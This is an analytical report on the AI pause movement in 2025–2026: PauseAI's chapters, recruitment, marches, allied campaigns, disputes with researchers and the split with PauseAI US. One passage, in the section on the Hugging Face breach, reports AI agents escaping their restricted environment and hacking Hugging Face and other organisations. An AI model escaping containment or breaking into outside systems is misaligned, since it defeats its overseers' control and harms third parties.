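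By mid-2025 PauseAI had more than 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. By October 2026 it had groups in 17 countries, according to a Guardian article reposted by the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva. The groups differ in strength. France's chapter has staff and paying members, while the newer chapters in Romania and Spain were launching their first or second significant projects in 2025. PauseAI admits that some young groups ended because one or two volunteers became busy or moved away. Other countries have no movement. In Croatia, for example, nobody had organised a protest against AI by the autumn of 2026, according to srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*.

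PauseAI changed its leadership in December 2025. Fournes, who had built the French chapter, took charge of the central organisation, PauseAI Global. Meindertsma now chairs its board. Before then, about 20 people shared the leadership, and different people came to each meeting. A small paid team now makes the decisions, and a council of chapter leaders and senior volunteers advises it.

### Why politicians need to hear from voters

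PauseAI explains its theory of change with an imaginary member of the European Parliament who has just heard an excellent briefing. She accepts that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but acting would mean taking on an industry her own government wants to attract, and no voter has written to her about AI. So she returns to the subjects her voters do write about. If many of them had been writing about AI for six months, she could defend acting on the same briefing, and she might lose votes by doing nothing.

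Fournes compares this with finance, where he used to work. A fund manager who loses money when everyone else does can usually keep their clients, but one who loses money alone may not. Similarly, a politician who warns about AI before her colleagues do risks looking foolish. Speaking up is safer once many respectable people have said the same thing in public.

Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, identified four signs that make political leaders take a movement seriously: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthiness means members come across as serious and respectable. Unity means they ask for the same thing, and commitment means they will give up time or make other sacrifices to get it. PauseAI relies on experienced volunteers to show worthiness when they meet politicians, and expects its wider membership to show the other three. A larger membership can be less united,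 since many people join because of other complaints about AI.

Two cases cast doubt on how much voters matter. ControlAI persuaded more than 100 British politicians to sign its statement without a mass movement behind it, and governments agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without strong public pressure. PauseAI concedes the second point but argues that companies and governments have much stronger incentives to continue with AI, so politicians need more pressure to act. ControlAI's experience is compatible with this, since the British government still declined to support a ban on superintelligence. Signing a statement carries little political risk, and pressure from voters may matter more when politicians have to oppose their own party.

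PauseAI doesn't claim that a movement could achieve a pause alone. It lists five conditions:

- visible public demand
- agreement among experts and other leaders that a pause is the responsible choice
- enough political support in several major powers
- a technical and legal plan that is ready to use
- the ability to turn a crisis into political action

PauseAI thinks it can help with public demand, support in the major powers and the response to a crisis. It leaves the rest mostly to experts and policy organisations. Support in the major powers looks hardest to win, because PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia in June 2026, and an agreement without China would leave one of the two leading AI countries free to continue development.

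### How a new group starts

PauseAI Germany has a full-time volunteer who helps start local groups. First, someone offers to lead one, either an existing volunteer or a member of an effective altruism or AI safety group that PauseAI has contacted. The full-time volunteer then plans a first event with people in the city and travels there to help them hand out flyers and advertise online.

After the event, the group joins a monthly call with other German groups, and the national chapter tracks the group's progress with performance indicators. The chapter suggests topics and activities for meetings, but local volunteers often try their own ideas instead, and the chapter can reuse the ones that work. It also tries to keep the group going if the leader leaves. This addresses one of the most common weaknesses of volunteer groups, but it depends on somebody who can afford to work full time without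 pay.

Starting a national group takes more work. PauseAI asks the founder to describe the plan on its Discord server and contact the central team, which provides an email address, materials and advice. The founder then sets up a website, which can be a translated copy of PauseAI's own, and a group chat on an app popular in the country. PauseAI recommends a launch event like the one Fournes held in France. It advises booking a good venue a few months ahead and inviting speakers, journalists and potential volunteers. PauseAI reimburses the costs.

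Once a national group is running, it coaches local groups, organises national events, lobbies politicians and talks to the press. PauseAI Global offers small grants for these activities but encourages national groups to raise their own money. Most national groups have no paid staff.

Research on earlier movements suggests that founders should begin with people they know. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi in 1964. All of them believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to know other participants and to have organised before. A weekend march about AI is far less dangerous, so friendships may matter less for attendance than for finding someone to run a chapter.

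### The charter and the brand licence

PauseAI describes itself as a federation. Under its charter, chapters make most of their own decisions but must adopt PauseAI's core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. They can add to these documents but not contradict them. Every member signs the code of conduct. Local groups pass media enquiries to their national chapter, which sends important ones to PauseAI Global's communications director.

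PauseAI Global enforces these rules through a brand licence, a revocable agreement that allows a chapter to use the PauseAI name. It also wants to control chapters' web domains and social media accounts, but had not finished arranging this by June 2026. If a chapter dropped the demand for a pause and began endorsing a political party, PauseAI Global could take back the name, as well as the website and accounts if it controlled them.

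The licence makes it harder for a few people to take over a chapter and change its message, but they could still carry on under another name with most of the same members. Central control also puts chapters that follow the rules at risk, because a chapter could lose its website if the organisation that owns it goes bankrupt. PauseAI Global was short of money in 2026. Before signing such a licence, a national group should ask for a written promise that it can keep its website and contact list if the central organisation closes.

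### Organisers who train other organisers

PauseAI cannot afford to hire someone in every city, so it expects organisers to train more organisers. Ella Baker built parts of the American civil rights movement this way. Under this approach, a chapter leader teaches people to do the work instead of doing it all herself, and helps the best of them lead their own groups.

How well this works depends on how many organisers stay. If N is the number of organisers this year, s is the share who stay for another year and r is the number of new organisers each one trains, next year's number is

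N × (s + r).

Suppose a chapter has ten organisers who together train five new ones a year, so r is 0.5. If 60% of the original ten stay, the chapter grows to 11 organisers the next year. If only 40% stay, it shrinks to nine, even though it trained just as many people.

Much of the training takes place at conferences called PauseCon. At the first, in June 2025, dozens of volunteers learned about organising and AI policy and held a protest. About 80 people from 15 countries went to PauseCon Brussels in early 2026. PauseAI says that within weeks participants had founded PauseAI Belgium, launched the largest AI safety events held in Czechia that year, and started exploring lawsuits over governments' neglect of AI risk. Some of these people were probably already active and might have done the same things anyway. Still, a new national chapter is a good result for one conference if it lasts.

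### Writing to representatives

PauseAI's supporters can use a tool called Activoice to send a personalised email to their representatives in under a minute. Each chapter chooses which politicians to target. PauseAI's first coordinated campaign, around the AI summit in India in early 2026, involved 12 chapters and produced thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries. Even 5,000 emails would average only about 360 per country, but Activoice gave PauseAI its first reliable participation figures.

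Activoice helps voters work out which politicians to contact and what to say. Politicians may ignore a flood of similar emails, but PauseAI argues that they care less about how well people write than about how many write and how seriously those people take the issue. Activoice increases the number of emails, but each one is weaker evidence of commitment because it took less effort to send. A chapter could get around this by using Activoice to find interested people and then asking some of them to visit their representative in person.

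### What the chapters report

The results below are self-reported. Most date from June 2026, and PauseAI does not seem to have updated them by December.

| Place | Reported results |
|---|---|
| France | More than 100 paying members; ten new local groups since December 2025; more than 1,000 emails to decision-makers and protests in three cities during a campaign about jobs |
| Germany | Briefings for more than 40 members of the Bundestag; 152 professors signed a statement supporting red lines |
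| Britain | 60 policymakers signed an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind; a film screening and a debate in Parliament |
| European Parliament | A conference that eight members attended |

The French chapter is the strongest on these measures. It asked candidates in local elections to make pledges on AI safety, and it packaged its G7 summit campaign so that other chapters could reuse it. Its jobs campaign was part of a wider PauseAI effort to attract people who worry that AI will replace them and then talk to them about catastrophic risks. *Le Monde* reported on the chapter's survey for the jobs campaign.

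Germany's briefings reached about 6% of the Bundestag's 630 members. That is close to the share of British MPs who signed ControlAI's statement, but attending a briefing does not commit a politician to anything. The eight members at the Brussels conference were about 1% of the European Parliament. After the conference, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, proposed extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI so that it could restrict development once models pass certain levels of capability. PauseAI credits the conference with prompting the proposal, which is not yet a rule.

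The British letter is the most interesting case because Google DeepMind's behaviour later changed. An article in *Time* about the letter revealed that the company had not given the UK AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. *One year of PauseAI UK* points out that the company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months later. The publicity may have helped, but the company could already have planned this.

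PauseAI UK's account also drew questions about scale. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* wanted to know whether one of its claims about MPs meant one or two of them or dozens, and remembered hearing that it was closer to one or two. The reader also questioned a scenario in which the chapter had 10,000 highly dedicated volunteers. If it had ten at the time, it would need about

log₂(10,000 / 10) ≈ 10 doublings.

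The reader thought this would take around six years.

PauseAI says its chapters had mostly planned their public successes of early 2026 before the new leadership and charter arrived. Those successes therefore show what the chapters could do with central money, staff and contacts, but are not evidence that the federation's new rules work.

### The London march of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and a new campaign called Pull the Plug led a march through London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the peak crowd at about 300. Only a few dozen people had come to PauseAI's protest the previous summer.

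Other counts varied widely. PauseAI (2026) announced that more than 300 people had marched, while Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a participant wrote that she had marched with thousands of people, which is almost certainly wrong because the organisers claimed far fewer.

Many people had come for reasons other than the risk of extinction. Transformer met illustrators who feared that AI would replace them, and others who were angry about data centres and their use of water. One speaker, who had won a lawsuit against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. This variety helped make the crowd bigger but made its demands less clear.

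Real Media's *Pull the Plug* reports that the march ended in a church hall, where dozens of people discussed what to do next. PauseAI says those who had come because of present-day harms decided for themselves that they wanted a pause. If so, a campaign can recruit people through their existing worries and still keep a single demand. But this is PauseAI's own account, and people who stay for a discussion after a march are likely to be the most sympathetic.

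PauseAI UK marched through London again in November 2026, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds took part. Turnout in London had grown from about 20 in May 2024 to about 300 in February 2026, doubling roughly every five and a half months. At that rate, about 900 people would have marched in November. A journalist would more likely use "hundreds" for a smaller crowd, though it could mean 900. PauseAI UK also seems to have organised the November march without Pull the Plug, so it may have drawn on fewer networks.

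### Other ways to organise

Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug around the beginning of 2026. They want citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people who hear evidence and deliberate, to make legally binding decisions about AI. By October the group had about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40. An anonymous person in the AI industry helps fund it.

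Its members disrupt events. In the autumn of 2026 a few of them interrupted a dinner at a London hotel where an executive from the chip company Nvidia was due to speak. They unfurled a banner, shouted until staff pushed them out, and posted a video. Earlier, a member had climbed on a chair at an AI conference and given a speech that got 153,000 likes on Instagram. Disruption can get a lot of attention with very few people, though those who like a video may not come to a meeting. Protesters also face legal risks. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, apparently the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action. Fournes calls such tactics "extremely counterproductive".

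**Humans in Control.** Gates started this American campaign in January 2026. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate organisation 350.org, took over as executive director in August. The campaign looks for volunteers in smaller cities and rural areas, and among students and parents. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. The method resembles PauseAI's, but Humans in Control concentrates on states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, where volunteers can question candidates who are still forming their views on AI.

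A few hundred active people could plausibly matter more in a small early-voting state than in San Francisco. But Humans in Control wants the next president to act in early 2029, which would be too late if Rodriguez is right about how soon outsiders could lose their influence. The group also supports efforts to influence the current administration. It held a few presentations in its first months and planned a national day of presentations for 14 November 2026. The group thinks it is too early to know whether its volunteers will stay and lead teams without close help from staff.

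**Stop the AI Race** asks the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same. A company can agree without falling behind its rivals, so the demand is easier to accept than an unconditional pause. The campaign's leader, Michaël Trazzi, is a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. In July 2026 the campaign planned to protest outside Anthropic's headquarters every day until the company agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026). One protester had lost his job as a copywriter soon after his employer started using AI tools, but he was more worried about the threat to civilisation.

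**Irreplaceable.** Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026. On 20 October it led a national walkout for a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) counts 50 cities and college campuses, while UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, citing France 24, gives more than 50 cities. Irreplaceable could organise the walkout within about two months of launching because it worked with groups that already had members. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including the climate group Sunrise Movement, the union National Nurses United, Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race, but not PauseAI.

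Nobody seems to have published a national attendance figure. About two dozen people came in San Francisco, and the same turnout at every site would have totalled around 1,200. Boston may well have drawn more, since organisers expected students from seven universities and colleges, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026).

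The coalition's breadth also affected its message. In Boston, the president of the state teachers' union asked for "educators, not ed-tech" (Boston 25 News, *From classrooms to State House*, 2026). Schools can meet that demand without slowing the development of advanced AI. A national AI safety group that joins such a coalition can reach far more people, but it has to make sure that its own demand is included in what the coalition asks of politicians.

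### The surge after the Hugging Face breach

Two events in the summer of 2026 brought campaigns many new supporters. In July OpenAI's agents escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped testing and hacked other organisations. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

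PauseAI had been receiving about 200 volunteer applications a month, or fewer than 50 a week. According to the Guardian article, sign-ups rose to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face breach and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, more than three months' worth at the earlier rate. Pull the Plug also gained members. One woman at the Nvidia dinner, a 28-year-old bartender, joined after the same two events and had never taken direct action before.

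PauseAI had prepared for a moment like this, drawing on the writers Mark and Paul Engler's argument that a single event can suddenly bring far more people into a movement than its existing organisers could recruit. The movement benefits only if it is ready. Earlier in 2026 PauseAI had built a rapid-response system and used it once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos. After Coxon resigned, Fournes urged readers to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and policymakers, join protests or speak out publicly. PauseAI organised demonstrations in Paris, London and Berlin that week.

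People on the street seemed more interested as well. When Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, handed out flyers outside an Underground station in south London, someone came up to talk every few minutes. Many were worried about schoolchildren's ability to think or about careless work in offices. Young people mentioned extinction more often.

PauseAI does not seem to have published how many of the newcomers stayed. In June 2026, when people were joining at less than a tenth of September's peak rate, it had already said that it could not take them in fast enough. Many of the 681 may have waited weeks for a reply, or never heard from a local organiser. But even if only one in twenty became a regular volunteer, PauseAI would have gained 34 in a week. Fournes also said that many existing volunteers had suddenly decided to give far more time, which may be more useful than the newcomers.

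San Francisco is a rough test of whether the surge brought more people onto the streets. Stop the AI Race organised the city's marches in March and July (Financial Express, *'Stop AI Race'*, 2026). Protesters also rallied at a business conference soon after Coxon's resignation (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). In November the campaign held another protest to demand a treaty between the United States and China (Zougla, *Σαν Φρανσίσκο*, 2026). Five days later, protesters gathered outside Anthropic as its shares began trading (Elbadil, *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم*, 2026).

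| Date in 2026 | Protesters in San Francisco | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March | Nearly 200 (organiser's count) | Financial Express |
| 11 July | About 400 | Financial Express |
| 17 September | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October | About two dozen | KQED |
| 14 November | About 150 | Zougla |
| 19 November | About 90 | Elbadil |

The largest of these protests took place before the Hugging Face breach became public. The September, October and 19 November protests were smaller partly because they were on weekdays. But turnout also fell by more than half between 11 July and 14 November, which were both Saturdays. The wave of online sign-ups has not produced larger crowds, at least in San Francisco. London may be different, since hundreds of people protested outside the technology company Palantir's office there in the autumn.

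Some of the new interest went into local disputes instead. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity about 100 years old and better known for defending green belt land, says its list of supporters grew from 400 to 4,000 as it opposed new data centres. Its supporters study cooling systems and the electricity grid, and send freedom of information requests. Most of them may never campaign for an international pause, but the charity gives them specific work near home. PauseAI's chapters could keep more newcomers by doing the same.

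## Disputes between campaigners and researchers

Campaigners and researchers mostly agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they have argued for years about what to do. The dispute matters more because campaigners, whom Gates considers badly underfunded, often depend on donors who are closer to the researchers. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on whether to pause AI development, and two of its essays set out positions that people still defend.

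In "The Case for AI Advocacy to the Public", Holly Elmore, who now runs PauseAI US, distinguished the inside game, in which experts advise officials and companies, from the outside game of protests and public appeals. People in AI safety had put most of their effort into the inside game, and she thought the two approaches would work better together. She wanted an indefinite global pause on the most advanced AI, partly because the public could easily understand the demand.

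Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued against a pause in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire". In her view, researchers learn to make AI safe by building systems, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, so a pause would leave them studying outdated models. She was optimistic about this work because researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. She also expected a pause that left out some countries to push research into places with weaker rules, and thought a global one would require alarming enforcement powers.

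### Whether a pause is a sound demand

Belrose worried about what would happen when a pause ended, because companies could keep buying better chips while they waited. If the computing power available for training grows by a factor g each year, a pause of t years could end with a sudden increase of

g^t.

If computing power doubled every year, the first model after a three-year pause could use eight times (2^3) as much as the last model before the pause. AI might then improve too quickly for researchers to find and correct its faults.

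This is a good objection to a pause that only stops companies from training models. An agreement that also limited the supply of chips would make the jump smaller. *One year of PauseAI UK* proposes an international AI Safety Agency to regulate the pause, and argues that enforcement is feasible because the supply chain for AI chips is concentrated. The agency could monitor chip factories and large data centres instead of everyone's computers. The United States and China would still have to agree, and enforcement would get harder if developers learned to build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

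By late 2026 much of the AI industry had moved closer to the campaigners' position. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed to "pace the frontier", which Astral Codex Ten welcomed as one of many steps needed. Staff at AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Pamela Mishkin organised a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff for employees who wanted to hold their chief executives to the promise.

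Slowing down is a weaker demand than stopping. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, started the September discussion with an essay that proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A company could do all this and still train more capable models. That October, in an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira titled *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Elmore called a pause the simplest first step, because people should stop making a problem worse before they work out how to solve it.

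PauseAI Global is more flexible about the pause. Fournes calls it an instrument and says a large movement would also help win red lines, an international AI agency or ways of checking that countries keep their promises. A commenter from the French safety centre CeSIA wanted a pause of at least a couple of years, or at minimum the ability to pause, but thought there were better ways to present this to policymakers. A national group can therefore ask its government to help build the ability to pause without first deciding whether to use it.

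The Hugging Face breach gives each side of the 2023 debate some support. OpenAI discovered a serious fault by running its agents, as Belrose would have expected. But the agents breached another company's security, and campaigners object to experiments that put outsiders at risk.

### Whether public pressure helps or provokes a backlash

AI safety researchers were once wary of publicity, partly because they feared that telling the world how powerful AI could become would encourage people to build it. According to Transformer, this fear was reasonable in hindsight, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* made the danger famous but also helped inspire OpenAI's founding.

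The fear of alerting governments and investors to what AI might do is a weaker argument for silence now that they already know. Transformer argues that the AI safety field's secrecy left an opening for lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, complained two years earlier that the field focused on fundraising and private deals and neglected its public image.

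Another objection is that companies or politicians could take over a successful movement. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen relayed the argument that this could leave China alone in the lead. He supports advocacy for a halt and doesn't think this outcome is likely enough to outweigh the benefits. Another reader replied that any attempt at regulation carries the same risk, which is true, although a private negotiation may be harder to take over than a public movement.

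PauseAI's defence is to make a single, precise demand, so that everyone can see when somebody has changed it. It also relies on experienced volunteers. At one meeting of national chapters, an Australian volunteer described a proposal for ethical investment guidelines that would take AI risk into account. Within minutes, a colleague who had worked on climate change warned that companies could set up a sham consortium to make themselves look responsible.

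The AI industry organised against regulation through Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. But Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the fund received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. By then, political funds that support AI safety had become a major force, and voters wanted regulation. The industry's spending does not seem to have turned them against AI safety.

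American politicians became more receptive that autumn. PauseAI US took constituents to meet their representatives about four days after Jacob Coxon's public warning. Elmore told Shapira that congressional offices suddenly wanted details, including examples of possible laws. Shapira, who volunteers for PauseAI US, had recently heard a congressional staff member rule out a treaty. He says that a couple of weeks later, staff were asking how much money the American AI safety institute should get.

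These are two campaigners' anecdotes, and an AI researcher's resignation had caused politicians' sudden interest in discussing AI. Still, those politicians could talk to voters who had already prepared. The commenter from CeSIA pointed out that governments sometimes act without such voters. The American government withdrew foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable model, for example, although no visible public movement had asked for it. Fournes conceded the point, but replied that if no voters care about a decision a leader makes overnight, another leader can reverse it just as quickly.

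### Whether simple messages damage accuracy

Fournes argues that a movement needs one clear demand, because people can't rally around a long list of carefully qualified policies. David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 debate, pointed out that people used the word "pause" for quite different proposals. Campaigns still differ in what they mean by it. PauseAI Global wants a binding treaty, whereas the campaign Stop the AI Race asks companies to promise to pause if their rivals do.

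This is acceptable in a slogan if the campaign also publishes a precise version. Politicians should be able to find out which systems the pause would cover, how long it would last and who would check compliance. A researcher who supports only part of the plan can then say which part.

Campaigns can also simplify by leaving things out. A participant in the London march of February 2026 complained that a PauseAI representative's speech didn't mention extinction. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders did speak about it that day, so the omission was probably limited to one speech. The participant also disputed PauseAI's claim that the discussion afterwards had won people over to a pause, saying that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their concerns, and nobody seemed to change their mind. The organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march.

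Morgan (2026) describes a banner used by Stop AI, an American group that practises civil disobedience. It read "AI Will Kill Us All", a far more certain claim than most researchers would make. A new leader, Matthew Hall, thought people who became too frightened would stop listening, and the group began to talk about other risks as well. One of its founders, Sam Kirchner, apparently considered this a retreat and stormed out of a planning meeting in November 2025.

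Researchers have more to lose from an exaggerated slogan than most volunteers do, because officials consult researchers for their judgement. Fournes says that Yoshua Bengio and people like him keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle. PauseAI therefore has fewer famous supporters, but governments may take Bengio's warnings more seriously.

### Whether to ally with other causes

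At the London march, Fournes told the crowd that people worried about safety, jobs, art and democracy had all reached the same conclusion, which was to slow down. Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug also thought the different sides had to come together. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an American campaign for AI regulation, told Transformer that people could worry about present problems and still believe in "Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

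Researchers have traditionally worried that ordinary concerns about AI would lead lawmakers to leave the risk of extinction out of new laws altogether. One musician at the march, for example, suggested a kind of licence that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. Such a scheme could stop people from generating silly pictures while letting a company carry on with dangerous research that the authorities considered legitimate.

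PauseAI worries about looking opposed to technology in general, and says it will not associate with general anti-AI feeling. But it marched with Pull the Plug, whose supporters include many people who dislike most uses of AI. The march is compatible with PauseAI's stated policy only if PauseAI chooses its partners event by event and keeps control of its own demand.

A joint statement carries less risk than a permanent coalition. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. So did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. These organisations could endorse the declaration without agreeing on a full programme, which they would struggle to do.

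Humans First tried to bring conservatives and progressives into one organisation but gave up. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the AI safety movement, reports that the campaign decided in 2026 to concentrate on conservative activists and that its progressive staff were to start a separate group. The newsletter calls the campaign "astroturf", a fake grassroots movement created by donors. Any AI safety group that pays for a coalition can expect this accusation and should disclose its funders before someone else does.

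A national group should ask what each ally would accept as success. Campaigners against data centres could count it as a success when a company moves a data centre to another country, although this does nothing about loss of control of AI. Autonomous weapons may be a better shared issue. The research organisation Social Change Lab found that this issue was the most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, and it already raises questions about human control.

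### Whether working with AI companies compromises researchers

Elmore believes it is wrong to work for AI companies or defend them. She thinks politeness will not help, because the people she criticises don't want to hear that they are doing wrong. Alvaro Cuba, one of three employees at PauseAI US in mid-2026, extends this criticism to sales and design staff, arguing that they could work elsewhere. He says that without such criticism, people who announce a job at an AI company on Twitter would receive only praise.

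Shapira made a similar argument in the comments on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, saying that if advanced AI will probably kill everyone soon, people who speed it up are doing something bad and others can judge them for it. One reader replied that it matters whether the people speeding it up know this. The argument also won't persuade an employee who thinks a careful company makes catastrophe less likely, because that employee rejects its first premise.

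Belrose's 2023 essay contains the best reply on behalf of safety researchers. If they learn mainly by studying the most capable systems, many have to work at or with the companies that own those systems. After the failures of summer 2026, one commenter asked whether campaigners ever regretted discouraging safety researchers from taking such jobs. Another thought it reasonable to work at these companies almost exclusively on safety, or to make a detailed public commitment about how to use one's influence there.

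Both sides can cite Coxon's case. His warning reached Congress partly because he had worked at Anthropic, so taking the job helped. But he gave the warning as he left, and an employee who hopes to stay may say much less.

Researchers' financial and professional ties deserve more attention than who employs them. A researcher with valuable shares in an AI company has a reason to believe the company is careful. Someone at an independent institute who needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to avoid offending it. Before asking either to advise a minister, a national group should find out what they own and what they have agreed not to discuss.

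Elmore has gone further and called for "Nuremberg trials" of AI company employees, including safety researchers. One supporter wanted fair trials under existing laws against reckless endangerment. Opponents said the phrase suggested punishing people under laws that did not exist when they acted. They also argued that people fight harder when they have no way to retreat. A safety researcher is less likely to write a paper that campaigners could show to politicians if those campaigners want to put her on trial.

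### The split in PauseAI

PauseAI Global and PauseAI US began as parts of one movement but were legally separate. Elmore led PauseAI's first American protest in 2023. According to PauseAI, PauseAI US registered as a non-profit in California on 24 January 2024. PauseAI still listed Elmore and her organisation among its national chapters at some point after Fournes took over PauseAI Global in December 2025.

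In June 2026, PauseAI Global's fundraising post described PauseAI US as a separate organisation with a different approach. Dave Kasten, the reader who refused to support either organisation, said that Elmore had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, and had compared him to a supporter of slavery. Another reader thought Elmore had understandably misread a joke of his as praise for AI companies.

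PauseAI Global then emailed its volunteers, probably around the beginning of September 2026, to withdraw its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* reproduces the email and has no clear date, but one commenter refers to 4 September 2026 as the current date. Later that month, Astral Codex Ten called the split recent and acrimonious.

PauseAI Global explained that campaigners should criticise harmful actions without attacking people's character. It said such attacks conflicted with its commitment to non-violence, and that a movement could not win by vilifying people it hoped to persuade. It believed the AI safety community was starting to support a pause, and it wanted to make changing sides easy.

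Elmore had already defended her approach, saying that her posts represented the worldview PauseAI US was trying to express. According to a commenter's summary of one of her essays, she thinks polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, and that an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind. She also says confrontational criticism brings in donations and volunteers. In October she stressed that PauseAI US was a separate organisation with its own name and website, and talked about its progress in Congress.

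Outsiders disagreed with both organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about AI, said that in PauseAI Global's place he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change his own organisation's name, though he did not endorse all of PauseAI Global's reasons. Another commenter understood Ngo to fear that PauseAI Global would never be able to admit that anyone was acting in bad faith. Shapira thought that Elmore had not explained some of her judgements enough, but that her bluntness made it easier for others to speak up.

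PauseAI Global's rule makes little sense as a general principle, because whether a chief executive keeps promises is a matter of character, and the public needs to know it before trusting a company to regulate itself. The rule works better as a limit on an organisation's official statements. One commenter suggested that organisations should report what people did, such as dropping a safety commitment, and leave it to individuals to conclude that someone is untrustworthy. Elmore could not easily rely on this distinction, because she had said her personal posts represented PauseAI US.

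Funding may have played a part. A commenter claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had turned PauseAI Global down because the fund no longer supported advocacy or anything resembling a call for violence, even a joke in which a fictional character recommended it. The commenter speculated that this had made PauseAI Global anxious about offending donors. The fund had previously supported PauseAI US, so any such rule must be fairly new. Neither the fund nor PauseAI Global seems to have confirmed the story.

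The split has also left PauseAI Global without a chapter in the United States, where most leading AI companies are based. Before the split, one potential donor had held back from donating because PauseAI Global did not operate in the United States or China. He guessed that a treaty started by American politicians was about three times as likely to succeed as one started by Australian politicians. Astral Codex Ten sided with PauseAI Global but told Americans that they could still join PauseAI US despite its flaws, try Stop the AI Race, or ask PauseAI Global about its plans for the United States.

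### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Between 3 and 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Fortune names him as the alleged attacker. Officers reportedly found a document in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives.

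According to Transformer, the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Its list of risks describes an association with violence as catastrophic unless the group acts fast.

Posting 34 messages on an open server did not make him a member of PauseAI, and the messages do not show that anyone there encouraged him. He had also written about extinction on his own blog, drawing on ideas that researchers spread long before PauseAI existed, so researchers who avoid PauseAI could still face the same questions. Within two days, police arrested two more people, reportedly unconnected to him, for shooting at the house.

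It is hard to tell how much the attack affected other groups' willingness to work with PauseAI. No major organisation seems to have announced it was cutting ties because of the attack. Five months later, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten was still sending readers to PauseAI, but the Irreplaceable coalition left PauseAI off its list of partners for the October walkout. The reason could have been the attack, the split, or that nobody asked. Some people had kept their distance anyway, and PauseAI's critics had complained about Elmore for other reasons.

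Fortune reported that Stop AI was committed to non-violence and said it had removed Kirchner and its other well-known founder, Guido Reichstadter, in 2025. But Morgan writes that Reichstadter left that August amid internal disputes. A group that keeps clear records of who belongs to it and when people leave can answer questions about its membership sooner.

Campaigns need to try to prevent violence as well as condemn it afterwards. An organiser can keep volunteer work in a private space for people who have signed the code of conduct, and ask moderators to watch the public chat for threats. Two people should know in advance when to contact the police. These precautions would not identify every dangerous person, since moderators may have no reason to act on someone who never posts a threat.

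### Managing the differences

Separate legal entities are the most common arrangement. According to an older PauseAI page, national groups typically have their own entity, website and strategy. PauseAI says that PauseAI UK, for example, became a company on 28 December 2023. A separate entity can hire its own staff, hold its own money and follow local charity law, and it is normally responsible for its own debts.

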